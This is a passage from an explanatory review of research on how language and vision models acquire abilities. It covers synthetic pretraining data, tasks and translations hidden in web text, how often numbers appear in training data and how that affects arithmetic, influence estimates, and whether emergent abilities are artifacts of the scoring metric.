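All of these systems needed more than a million photographs to train the linear classifier that recognised objects. Pretraining used no photographs, but the programs that generated its images were designed to reproduce some of the statistics of photographs. Researchers had measured how the strength of patterns in natural images depends on their frequency, and Baradad and colleagues built that relationship into the shaped noise. They also added oriented streaks to the generator's output because natural images have them.

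Baradad and colleagues found that variety mattered as well as realism, and that the most realistic images did not always give the best features. Real photographs had less of an advantage in smaller experiments on medical and aerial images, and on tasks such as judging shapes and distances.

### Brackets before English

When researchers train a language model on artificial data, they usually do so before ordinary training on text, and they call this stage pre-pretraining. Hu and colleagues used strings of brackets in which every bracket that opens must later close. In the nested version, the most recently opened bracket has to close first. The table shows what a model has to work out at several points in the string `( [ ] { ( ) } )` to predict the next closing bracket.

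| String so far | Still open | What can close next |
|---|---|---|
| `( [` | `( [` | `]` |
| `( [ ]` | `(` | `)` |
| `( [ ] {` | `( {` | `}` |
| `( [ ] { ( )` | `( {` | `}` |
| `( [ ] { ( ) }` | `(` | `)` |

The model has to look back past completed pairs to the matching open bracket, which may be far away. English requires something similar. In "The keys that the man beside the cabinets lost are here", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", not the nouns in between.

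A second version lets different types of bracket cross, as in `( [ ) ]`. The model no longer needs to remember the order in which the brackets opened, but it must keep a separate count for each type:

d(i) = opening brackets − closing brackets among the first i symbols

A string is valid if this count never falls below zero for any type and ends at zero for all of them. Crossing dependencies of this kind are rare in human languages, though Swiss German has some. The crossing version still worked best. Hu and colleagues suggest that a good artificial language has to resemble the hierarchical structure of natural language, and that transformers, the networks behind current language models, must be able to learn it reliably. They compared only four artificial languages, so this explanation is plausible but not well tested.

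In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on simple exercises with random symbols, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or merging two lists.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used moving patterns on a grid of 12 × 12 cells. Their method works as follows:

1. Each cell starts in one of ten states, chosen at random.
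2. A small neural network with random parameters serves as the rule. It sets each cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours.
3. The program applies the rule repeatedly and records the grid each time.
4. It keeps only sequences that a standard file compressor cannot shrink to less than half their size, which removes patterns that are too simple.
5. It turns each block of 2 × 2 cells into one token, the unit that a language model reads. In ordinary text, a token is usually a word or part of one.

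Every sequence has a new rule, so the model can't memorise one. To predict the next grid, it has to work out the rule from the earlier grids.

All three teams report large savings from small amounts of artificial data.

| Artificial data | Artificial tokens | Natural tokens in the comparison | Reported saving for the same performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets (Hu and colleagues) | 30 million | 1.63 billion | 33% of all tokens |
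| Exercises with symbols (Jiang and colleagues) | 2.1 million | 655 million | 45% of natural text |
| Cellular automata (Lee and colleagues) | 164 million | 4 to 98 billion | 23 to 38% of all tokens |

The last row converts the reported speed-up of 1.3 to 1.6 times into a share of tokens. Lee and colleagues also found that their models had 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity at the end of training. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices. The gains on reasoning tests varied more. With 32 attempts per question, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

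More artificial data did not always help. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with a smaller model, 30 million tokens of crossing brackets worked best, and training on more than that made the model worse at English.

### Ruling out a warm-up effect

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, training first on random strings made the model worse. This is evidence against the idea that any first stage of training would help simply by bringing a network's parameters into a convenient range. Training on additional English for the same number of steps also helped less than training on brackets.

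Hu and colleagues then made imitations of the bracket data that matched the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but did not follow the rule that every bracket must close. Closer imitations worked better, but none worked as well as the real bracket data. A language of repeated strings such as `123123` did not improve the prediction of English at any length of training, but it made models better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

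Jiang and colleagues tested individual skills in very small transformers. In one task, the model reads 30 pairs of markers and values, then must give the value paired with one of the markers. Models trained only on this task were right about 10 per cent of the time. Models that first trained on nested brackets reached 98 per cent, presumably because both tasks involve finding a matching item earlier in the sequence.

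The effect depended on the kind of data. For adding numbers written in reverse, pretraining on a simple cellular automaton raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while pretraining on removing duplicates lowered it to 45 per cent. If pretraining were only a general warm-up, its effects should not differ this much.

They also tried to reproduce the gains without the structure:

- Shuffling the symbols within the artificial sequences removed the benefit.
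- Shuffling the trained parameters within each layer, which keeps their overall sizes the same, removed most of it. Only sorting kept part of its gain.
- Pretraining had made some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look up earlier tokens, concentrate on fewer tokens. Forcing this concentration on a network without pretraining did not produce the same improvement.

These controls are strong evidence that networks learn specific, reusable operations from artificial data. But Jiang and colleagues ran them on small algorithmic tasks, so the controls do not show that the same operations account for the 45 per cent saving on web text.

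Hu and colleagues tested whether a model trained first on brackets and then on English reuses the same attention heads for both. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and switched off the other heads. The model did better on English with the bracket heads than with a random half, so the heads that had learned about brackets were still useful.

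### Machinery without facts

Bloem trained transformers on no text at all, only on about 20 million strings generated by random networks. Each string was 512 characters long, for a total of roughly 10 billion characters. He then gave the models passages from Wikipedia, a German book and program code, and had them predict the next character. They did substantially better than a simple method that counts which characters have followed which in the same passage, and larger models did better than smaller ones. A model not trained on German can do this by picking up regularities in the passage it is given.

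The same models could not solve some easy puzzles, such as repeating six random bits in reverse order. Bloem accepts that calling the method universal is a slight overstatement.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used one network, the generator, to write short programs that would be useful for training another, the learner, which predicts the programs' output. They rewarded the generator for programs whose output would move the learner's parameters further in the direction that recent training had been moving them. Rewarding difficulty alone would have favored random symbols, which are the hardest output to predict.

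The learner got steadily better at predicting web text, images, speech and melodies as computing power increased, although it had trained on none of them. It could also use examples in its input to work out how to reverse a string or add two numbers. A learner trained on randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly. Natural data did play a small part, because the team chose some training settings by measuring performance on web text and DNA.

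Cowsik and colleagues explain these results by separating two things that a model normally learns together. Universal structure is useful for many kinds of data, while contingent information is specific to the world that the data describe. They propose the following formula for a model's prediction error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information it has received, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Self-play can increase D_u indefinitely, but it leaves D_c unchanged, so the term with B never shrinks. The team did not measure D_c and D_u separately, so the formula is an interpretation of the results rather than a finding.

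Regardless of the formula, a model can learn general operations from artificial data, but not facts about the world. These operations include copying, looking up an earlier item, keeping track of nested structure and, in image networks, computing features that help to distinguish shapes and textures. A program that generates brackets would produce exactly the same strings if the capital of France were Lyon, so no model can learn from them that it is Paris. Nor could a model learn from them the medical facts that Rathi and Radford's filtered models lacked.

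When Lee and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues switched to real text, they replaced what the model had learned about individual tokens with random numbers. The earlier pretraining still helped, so the benefit must have come from how the model processes sequences. It is less clear which layers carry this benefit. Lee and colleagues found that it was mostly the attention layers. Jiang and colleagues found the same for program code, but for English, the layers between the attention layers, which process each token separately, mattered more.

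### When real text is plentiful

Lee and colleagues' largest model, with 3 billion parameters, kept its advantage from artificial data through 98 billion tokens of text. They take this as a sign that the benefits are "not fragile artifacts of initialization". The result is unexpected because a network can also learn to copy and to track nested structure from ordinary text, so artificial data should matter less as the amount of text grows, much as ImageNet pretraining did on COCO.

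Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They repeated one of the cellular-automaton experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of text, and found a similar gain, 5.4 per cent lower perplexity. They then changed only the size of the random numbers used to initialise the token representations, which improved the model trained without artificial data by 9.0 per cent. With the new setting, the cellular automata no longer made a measurable difference.

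The earlier controls could not have revealed this. Shuffling a pretrained network's parameters shows that their arrangement matters, but not whether a network without pretraining could have started from better values. Stern and colleagues did not look for the best amount of cellular-automaton data under the new setting or repeat the 3-billion-parameter run. Still, the gain disappeared when the baseline improved, so it is weak evidence of a lasting benefit.

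Further experiments used the best starting values for each method, chosen separately. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both brackets and cellular automata still helped. With 1 billion tokens, the best models with and without artificial data were equally good. A model therefore learns something useful from artificial data, but it can learn the same thing from a fairly modest amount of text.

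These experiments gave the artificial stage extra computing power. Stern and colleagues also tried using the same amount of computing on text instead, and text did at least as well in every comparison. When they limited the text to 100 million tokens, training on it repeatedly gave lower error than using part of the computing on artificial data. At the other extreme, a model with 881 million parameters and a budget of 50 billion tokens gained nothing from brackets or cellular automata. A few benchmark scores improved in the smallest runs, but an additional stage of ordinary web text raised them by about as much.

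The self-play results fit this pattern. Cowsik and colleagues continued training their learner on natural data and compared it with a randomly initialized network. The learner reached a low error on pictures after 421 million tokens instead of 588 million, and on sound after 320 million instead of 496 million, but the difference in error had narrowed considerably by the end of training. Their models had fewer than 25 million parameters. The token counts also exclude the computation used for self-play, which they justify by reusing one learner for several kinds of data. Bloem's models also learned faster on real data but finished at about the same level as models without pretraining.

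Forgetting may be part of the reason. Stern and colleagues tracked how well their models predicted the artificial data, and performance began to fall as soon as training switched to text. They saw the same decline when the first stage was program code, which shares many of its tokens with ordinary text, so they suspect that training on text gradually overwrites what the model learned before. Hu and colleagues' evidence that attention heads remain useful doesn't contradict the decline, because a model can lose the ability to predict brackets and still use some of the same heads for English.

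Making the artificial data 5 per cent of each batch throughout training prevented the forgetting. It did not significantly improve text prediction, although the team had not tuned the settings for those runs.

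## Next-word prediction and the tasks already in the text

Ordinary text, unlike a training set made only of brackets, can contain hidden examples of translation, question answering, summarisation and arithmetic, because people use writing for all of these tasks. A model that learns to predict such text gets practice at them. This complicates Memisevic's third example, the language model, which is also the best-known case of abilities that supposedly form as a by-product.

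### What one missing word can require

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, write the probability of a text x with tokens s₁ to sₙ as a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training makes real text more probable under the model by lowering the loss, which is the sum of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and less probable tokens add more.

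The table uses invented probabilities to show how three kinds of knowledge would reduce the loss on the sentence "The apples in the crate cost 3 euros a kilo in Rouen, a city in France, so for 4 kilos Anna paid 12 euros."

| Next word | What helps to predict it | Probability without this | Probability with it | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cost | "Apples" is plural, which rules out "costs" and "is" | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
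| France | Rouen is in France | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.9 |

The sentence doesn't mark one word as a grammar exercise and another as a sum. The model has to predict each word, and all three kinds of knowledge help. But sums are rare in most writing, so errors on them add little to the total loss, and a model can become quite good at predicting text while still being poor at arithmetic.

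### Why a predictor might learn to translate

Radford and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting a labelled dataset for every task. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Learning a single task means learning p(output | input). A general system has to do different things with the same input, so it needs p(output | input, task).
2. Language can express all three parts as one sequence. A translation example might consist of the words "translate to French", an English text and its French version.
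3. Supervised training would count only the errors on the French version. Language modelling counts the errors on the whole sequence, which includes the French version.
4. A model that predicts the whole sequence as well as possible therefore also translates as well as possible.

The last step applies to an ideal model, and the team did not know how close real training would come to it. In preliminary experiments with data laid out this way, large language models learned several tasks, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. Web pages are far messier than this data, and Radford and colleagues call it "speculation" that a big enough model would learn tasks from them.

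This argument relies on the data already containing tasks with their answers, whereas Memisevic argues for broad training on the grounds that a perfect predictor would have to know about the processes that produce the data. Radford and colleagues therefore wanted their training text to be as large and diverse as possible, so that it would contain demonstrations of many tasks, but they did not want to assume which tasks those would be. They collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points, which gave them about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

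They also removed non-English pages, yet about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly one part in 4,000. Some of it came with a translation. These are among the examples that the team found in its own training text:

| French | English in the same passage |
|---|---|
| Je ne suis pas un imbecile | I'm not a fool |
| Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose | Lie lie and something will always remain |
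| parfum | perfume |
| Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement | Patented without government warranty |
| As-tu aller au cinéma? | Did you go to the movies? |

The last French sentence is ungrammatical, so the demonstrations varied in quality. But the surrounding text often includes phrases that identify the task, such as "in French" or "which translates as". A model that learns what tends to follow such phrases has begun to learn what a request for a translation means.

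### GPT-2's scores

Without further training, GPT-2 set records on seven of eight datasets for predicting text, and its scores on other tasks ranged from impressive to barely better than guessing.

| Test | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text from the Penn Treebank (perplexity, lower is better) | 35.8 | 46.5, best earlier system |
| Predicting text from One Billion Word (perplexity, lower is better) | 42.2 | 21.8, best earlier system |
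| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA, % correct) | 63.2 | 59.2, best earlier system |
| Questions about a document (CoQA, F1) | 55 | 89, people |
| Summaries of news stories (ROUGE) | 21.4 | 21.0, three sentences picked at random |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5, best system trained without translation pairs |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | slightly higher for word-by-word substitution |
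| Factual questions (Natural Questions, % correct) | 4.1 | 30 to 50, systems that search documents |

F1, ROUGE and BLEU measure how much the model's words overlap with a human answer, summary or translation. The strongest result outside next-word prediction was on CoQA, where GPT-2 matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. Even there, it often seemed to follow simple rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. Radford and colleagues describe GPT-2's performance as "far from use-able" in practice.

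Some of these tests were not strictly zero-shot. For translation and factual questions, the team put example pairs into the prompt. For LAMBADA, they filtered out very common words that were unlikely to end a sentence from GPT-2's predictions. Without this filter, GPT-2 got 52.7 per cent right.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested GPT-2 on summarization by adding "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after each article. Without this prompt, the model's average ROUGE score, which measures overlap with reference summaries, fell from 21.4 to 15.0. The prompt worked because people online had already used "TL;DR" to label their own summaries, which gave the model examples to learn from.

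The GPT-2 team checked whether the test material was in the training text. On average, 3.2 per cent of the eight-word sequences in the test sets for text prediction also occurred in the training text, less than the 5.9 per cent that those test sets shared with their own training sets. This makes it unlikely that GPT-2 had memorised the tests. The tasks could still have been in the training text, because it could contain thousands of translations without including the ones in the test.

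### Learning from examples in the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's approach but trained a model more than a hundred times bigger, GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens. They tested it with an instruction alone, with one solved example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100.

| Test (% correct) | No examples | One example | Many examples | Fine-tuned system with document search |
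|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | |
| Restoring a word whose letters are rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 | |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |

GPT-2, given examples in the prompt, answered 4.1 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions correctly, while GPT-3 answered 29.9 per cent. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat a system that was fine-tuned for such questions and could look up documents. It still did badly at some tasks that involve comparing two sentences. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in both, it did no better than chance.

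The examples in the prompt can show a model what kind of answer to give, or they can teach it something it could not do before. On LAMBADA they probably did the first. Many passages can continue in several sensible ways, and the examples made clear that the answer had to be exactly one word. Accuracy rose from 76.2 to 86.4 per cent with the examples. They contained nothing about the test passages, so the knowledge needed to complete those passages must have come from pretraining.

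The word puzzles are better evidence of new learning. In one, the model has to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession". GPT-3 could rarely do this from an instruction alone but succeeded about two-thirds of the time when given 100 examples. Such puzzles are probably rare on the web, though Brown and colleagues could not confirm that they were absent. The results don't show whether the model learns the task from scratch when it reads the examples or recognises a pattern from its training. It may do something in between, since removing stray punctuation is a common task even if this exact puzzle is rare.

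### Thirty million translations

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, could translate although its developers had not deliberately included translation examples. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training data for translations. They used a program to label the language of each token, picked out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, and looked for sentences with nearly the same meaning in both. Only 0.34 per cent of passages contained a translation, but those passages yielded more than 30 million sentence pairs.

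The pairs were good enough to train a translation system. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary one from scratch on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs, and it scored 37.3 BLEU. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

Most of the translations in the data followed no fixed pattern, but some came with a short label in front. One of the most frequent labels was the name of each language in English followed by a colon, which is also how researchers usually prompt a language model for a translation. Another was the language's own name for itself, such as "Français:". Using these native names in the prompt improved zero-shot translation out of English by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, mostly because PaLM more often answered in the right language. With five examples in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference.

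To find out how much the translations mattered, the team trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without them. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English:

| Training data | 1 billion parameters, no examples | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, no examples | 8 billion, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
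| No passages with translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| No bilingual passages at all | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

Passages with translations made up 0.5 per cent of the training examples. Without them, the smaller model lost 59 per cent of its zero-shot translation score, while the larger one lost 8 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on text classified as English still scored 17.3 with no examples in the prompt, but its ability was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet.

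The larger model may have needed fewer demonstrations because it could connect languages through their shared words and meanings. Or it may have made better use of the text the filters missed. Briakou and colleagues aimed to remove most of each kind of text and acknowledge that some remained.

### Taking out every bilingual document

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a later removal test in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They tried to remove every document with more than one language, and trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on English and either French, German or Spanish. They then put back some of the removed documents. The scores are averages over both directions, with five examples in the prompt.

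| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| Only translations put back | 20.2 |
| Only other meaningful mixtures of languages put back | 12.4 |

The removed documents made up about 2 per cent of the data, and only about a seventh of them contained translations. The ones with translations, roughly 0.3 per cent of the training text, accounted for most of the difference. They came from sources such as bilingual thesis abstracts, dictionaries and Airbnb pages.

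When asked for German, the model trained without bilingual documents produced it only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the model trained on everything. When it did produce German, the translations were worse. For example, it translated "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" with the German for "family" in place of "kids". It had connected the two languages well enough to convey the general meaning, but it often missed the right word.

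The team's measurements inside the models fit this pattern. Using representations from a middle layer, the team correctly matched sentences with their translations 92.5 per cent of the time when the training data had no bilingual documents and 93.7 per cent when it did. For single words, the figures were 55.1 and 68.7 per cent.

Other abilities that involve several languages seemed to depend much less on bilingual documents. On one test with a passage in one language and the question and answer in another, scores fell from 30.4 to 27.5, and on a second such test they did not fall. Shao and colleagues also report little change in reasoning and understanding, but some of this evidence is weak. In one test, models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Guessing gives about 50 per cent, and most of the models scored between 50 and 55, so these scores cannot show that the ability survived.

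*OpenSeal* (2026) reports a similar contrast in an already pretrained model. When its developers replaced translated sentences with ordinary text in the same Southeast Asian languages, the model's score for translating into English fell from 38.0 to 23.2. Its scores on two tests of inference and common sense did not change significantly.

A model can still learn some translation from text that nobody selected for its translations. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, without deliberately including translations, and saved it 200 times during training. They regularly tested it on translating single words, with five examples in the prompt.

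At first the model mostly copied. At the peak, 56 per cent of its outputs were words wrongly copied from the question or the examples. Copying sometimes gave the right answer, since Spanish and Portuguese share many words. But when asked for the French for German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), the model copied the first letters and produced "irréparable". After about 11 billion tokens, it began to correctly translate words that don't resemble their translations. By the end, it translated 32 per cent of the words correctly. Körner and colleagues found small amounts of accidental translation in this data too, so their model shows how the ability develops but doesn't prove that it can develop without any translations in the data.

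*Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that a model trained first on translations and then on other text lost the ability to translate once the translations ran out. Pretraining apparently has to keep including translations, at least for models of this kind.

Some developers now include translations in the training data on purpose, so translation is no longer a by-product of their models' training. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained first on documents joined to their translations, then with ordinary pretraining. They did better at both translation and general language understanding than models given only ordinary pretraining of the same total length.

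### Sums with common and rare numbers

Arithmetic seems a better candidate for an ability that goes beyond the training text, because there are too many sums to memorise. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2 per cent of three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. The model's mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which also suggests calculation rather than recall.

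But this search covered only whole problems. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked at how often the individual numbers occurred. They tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training data, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. The model had to add or multiply numbers below 100 and numbers from 1 to 50. The team ranked the first numbers by how often they appear in the Pile and calculated

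gap = accuracy for the most frequent tenth − accuracy for the least frequent tenth

A system that had fully learned to multiply should have almost no gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J multiplied correctly 35.9 per cent of the time, and the gap was 77.6 points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2 per cent and the gap was 16.8 points. The model did over 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training data.

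Converting decades to years was an exception. With 16 examples, GPT-J got every question right and the gap disappeared, presumably because the model only had to add a zero.

Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the differences. Numbers such as 10 and 20 are common in text and also easy to multiply by, which complicates the comparison. This could not easily explain the difference between 24 and 23, though a single pair of numbers proves little. The results do show that GPT-J's multiplication was unreliable in a way that an average score would hide, and that searching the training data for exact sums is too narrow a test of how much a model's abilities depend on that data.

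### Which documents a calculation depends on

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to identify the documents that mattered for particular answers. Nobody can afford a separate data removal test for each of millions of documents, so the team used a formula from statistics to estimate how much each one had affected an answer:

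influence of d ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters and L is the loss on document d. The gradient ∇L describes how training on d would change the parameters, and H⁻¹ adjusts this for how the overall training loss curves around the current parameters. The term ∇f describes how such a change would affect f, the log-probability of the answer. A high score means the document made the answer more likely.

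Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to 5 million pieces of their pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

The answer appeared among the most influential documents for 55 per cent of factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For mathematical questions, it appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the answers to individual steps were somewhere in the 5 million documents sampled but not among the most influential ones, so gaps in the sample do not fully explain the difference.

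The influential documents for mathematics tended to explain or demonstrate a method. For slope questions, they included a short JavaScript function and a multiple-choice question about the formula. Documents giving the method in code or mathematics were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

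Ruis and colleagues sampled 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge a serious limitation: if the models relied on very rare documents containing the exact answers, the sample could have missed them. They consider this unlikely because the documents they did find were clearly relevant and simple arithmetic is a common subject. They also ignored the models' later fine-tuning and chose only types of question that the models could answer at least 80 per cent of the time, so the findings may not apply to harder reasoning.

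The results for Cohere's models are more compatible with those for GPT-J than they first appear, because a model can learn a method from many documents and still apply it less reliably to numbers it has seen less often. Neither study suggests that models learned arithmetic without examples of it. The data that most helped Cohere's models calculate slopes included lessons on how to do so.

### Tracing text in open models

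Outsiders can study this properly only if they have the training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, whose developers released all the training data, along with the code and intermediate versions of the models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for such models that finds stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in its trillions of training tokens.

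Exact matching is fast and reliable for copied text, but it misses lightly altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. If `total = price * count` becomes `bill = cost * n`, the calculation is the same but little of the text still matches. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the tool scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at finding the true source.

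An ability is even harder to trace, because a model can learn to calculate slopes without reproducing any line from the pages that explained how. If the tool finds no match, the model probably did not copy its answer, but the training text may still have taught it the task. Influence estimates test this more directly, and removing the data and retraining the model tests it most directly, which is why the translation experiments are the strongest evidence here.

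### What "not trained for" can mean

OpenAI did not choose translation as a task for GPT-2, and had even tried to remove French from the training text. GPT-2's ability to translate was emergent in the sense that it was a by-product. But the training text still contained French sentences with their English versions, and the training objective rewarded the model for predicting one from the other. Saying that GPT-2 was "not trained for" translation is therefore misleading about the data, even though its developers did not intend to teach it to translate.

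Radford and colleagues had no list of tasks, but they gathered varied text because they expected it to contain demonstrations of many. They showed that a model could learn from these demonstrations without anyone finding, labelling or sorting them. This is much more practical than building a dataset for every application, and it supports Memisevic's case for broad training. It gives less reason to expect abilities for which the text has no examples, and the small models that lost most of their translation skill suggest that breadth alone may not supply them.

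One reply is that a model can combine skills in ways that its training text never demonstrated. This is plausible because, if there are 1,000 basic skills, there are about 41 billion ways to choose four of them. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about seven for each combination, so most combinations could not have appeared in its training text. A request for a polite refusal in rhyme that mentions a tax deadline and avoids the letter "z" is probably new, although each part is familiar.

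GPT-3's sums are a modest example of going beyond the text in this way. There are a million possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and judging by the search, the training text contained few of the sums in either of the forms tested. The model must have produced most of its correct answers from more general patterns. But it got only about 10 per cent of five-digit additions right, so what it had learned extended to new cases much less far than the method of carrying, which a person can use to add numbers of any length.

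This kind of extension goes beyond memorising examples and makes language models useful for requests that nobody foresaw, but a model must still have learned the skills it combines. To measure how well models can combine skills, researchers would have to keep every skill in the training text while removing particular combinations, much as the *Something-Else* test did with actions and objects in videos.

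## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow

GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design, but its largest version, with about three times as many parameters as GPT-3, beat chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. These abilities are emergent in the threshold sense, meaning that scores stay close to random guessing up to some model size and then climb well above it.

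Their charts measure size mainly by the number of arithmetic operations in training, commonly estimated as six per parameter per token. For GPT-3, this gives about 3 × 10²³ operations.

One chart shows scores on a mix of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, a Google model family, the rise came at 68 billion.

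Another chart covers MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Two DeepMind model families, Gopher and Chinchilla, scored about 25 per cent with 7 billion parameters. The largest Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters, and the largest Chinchilla model, with 70 billion, scored well above that. But neither family had a model between 7 billion parameters and its largest, so the scores could have risen gradually in between.

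The size at which an ability appears can also differ from one model family to another. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues mention design changes and PaLM's training data, which contained more code and more text in other languages than LaMDA's, as possible reasons.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

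*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long, and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. Testers usually accept the answer only if every token is right, which happens with probability p⁵.

| Probability that a token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right (p⁵) |
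|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of fully correct answers becomes ten times as large, even though the model has not changed suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

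The probability of getting each token right, p, is likely to rise smoothly as models grow, because training loss tends to fall as a power of the number of parameters, N. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative, then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), and an answer of k tokens is fully right with probability exp(−k(N/c)^α). The longer the answer, the larger a model must be before its score rises visibly above zero. Small tests make the score stay at zero for longer. At p = 0.2, only about one five-token answer in 3,000 is fully right, so a test with a few hundred sums will probably record none.

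Schaeffer and colleagues checked these predictions on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy seemed to jump when the answers had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to get the correct answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they kept accuracy as the score but generated many more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance.

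They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed jumps came. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scores showed any sign of a jump. More than 92 per cent of the jumps that Wei had identified by hand involved one of two scores: exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and a score that gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and the other scores rarely showed a jump, so the 92 per cent probably doesn't just reflect how many tasks used these two scores.

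Schaeffer and colleagues also created such jumps on purpose. They trained image networks whose accuracy improved smoothly with size. When they counted a result as correct only if the network classified every picture in a group correctly, the improvement looked sudden.

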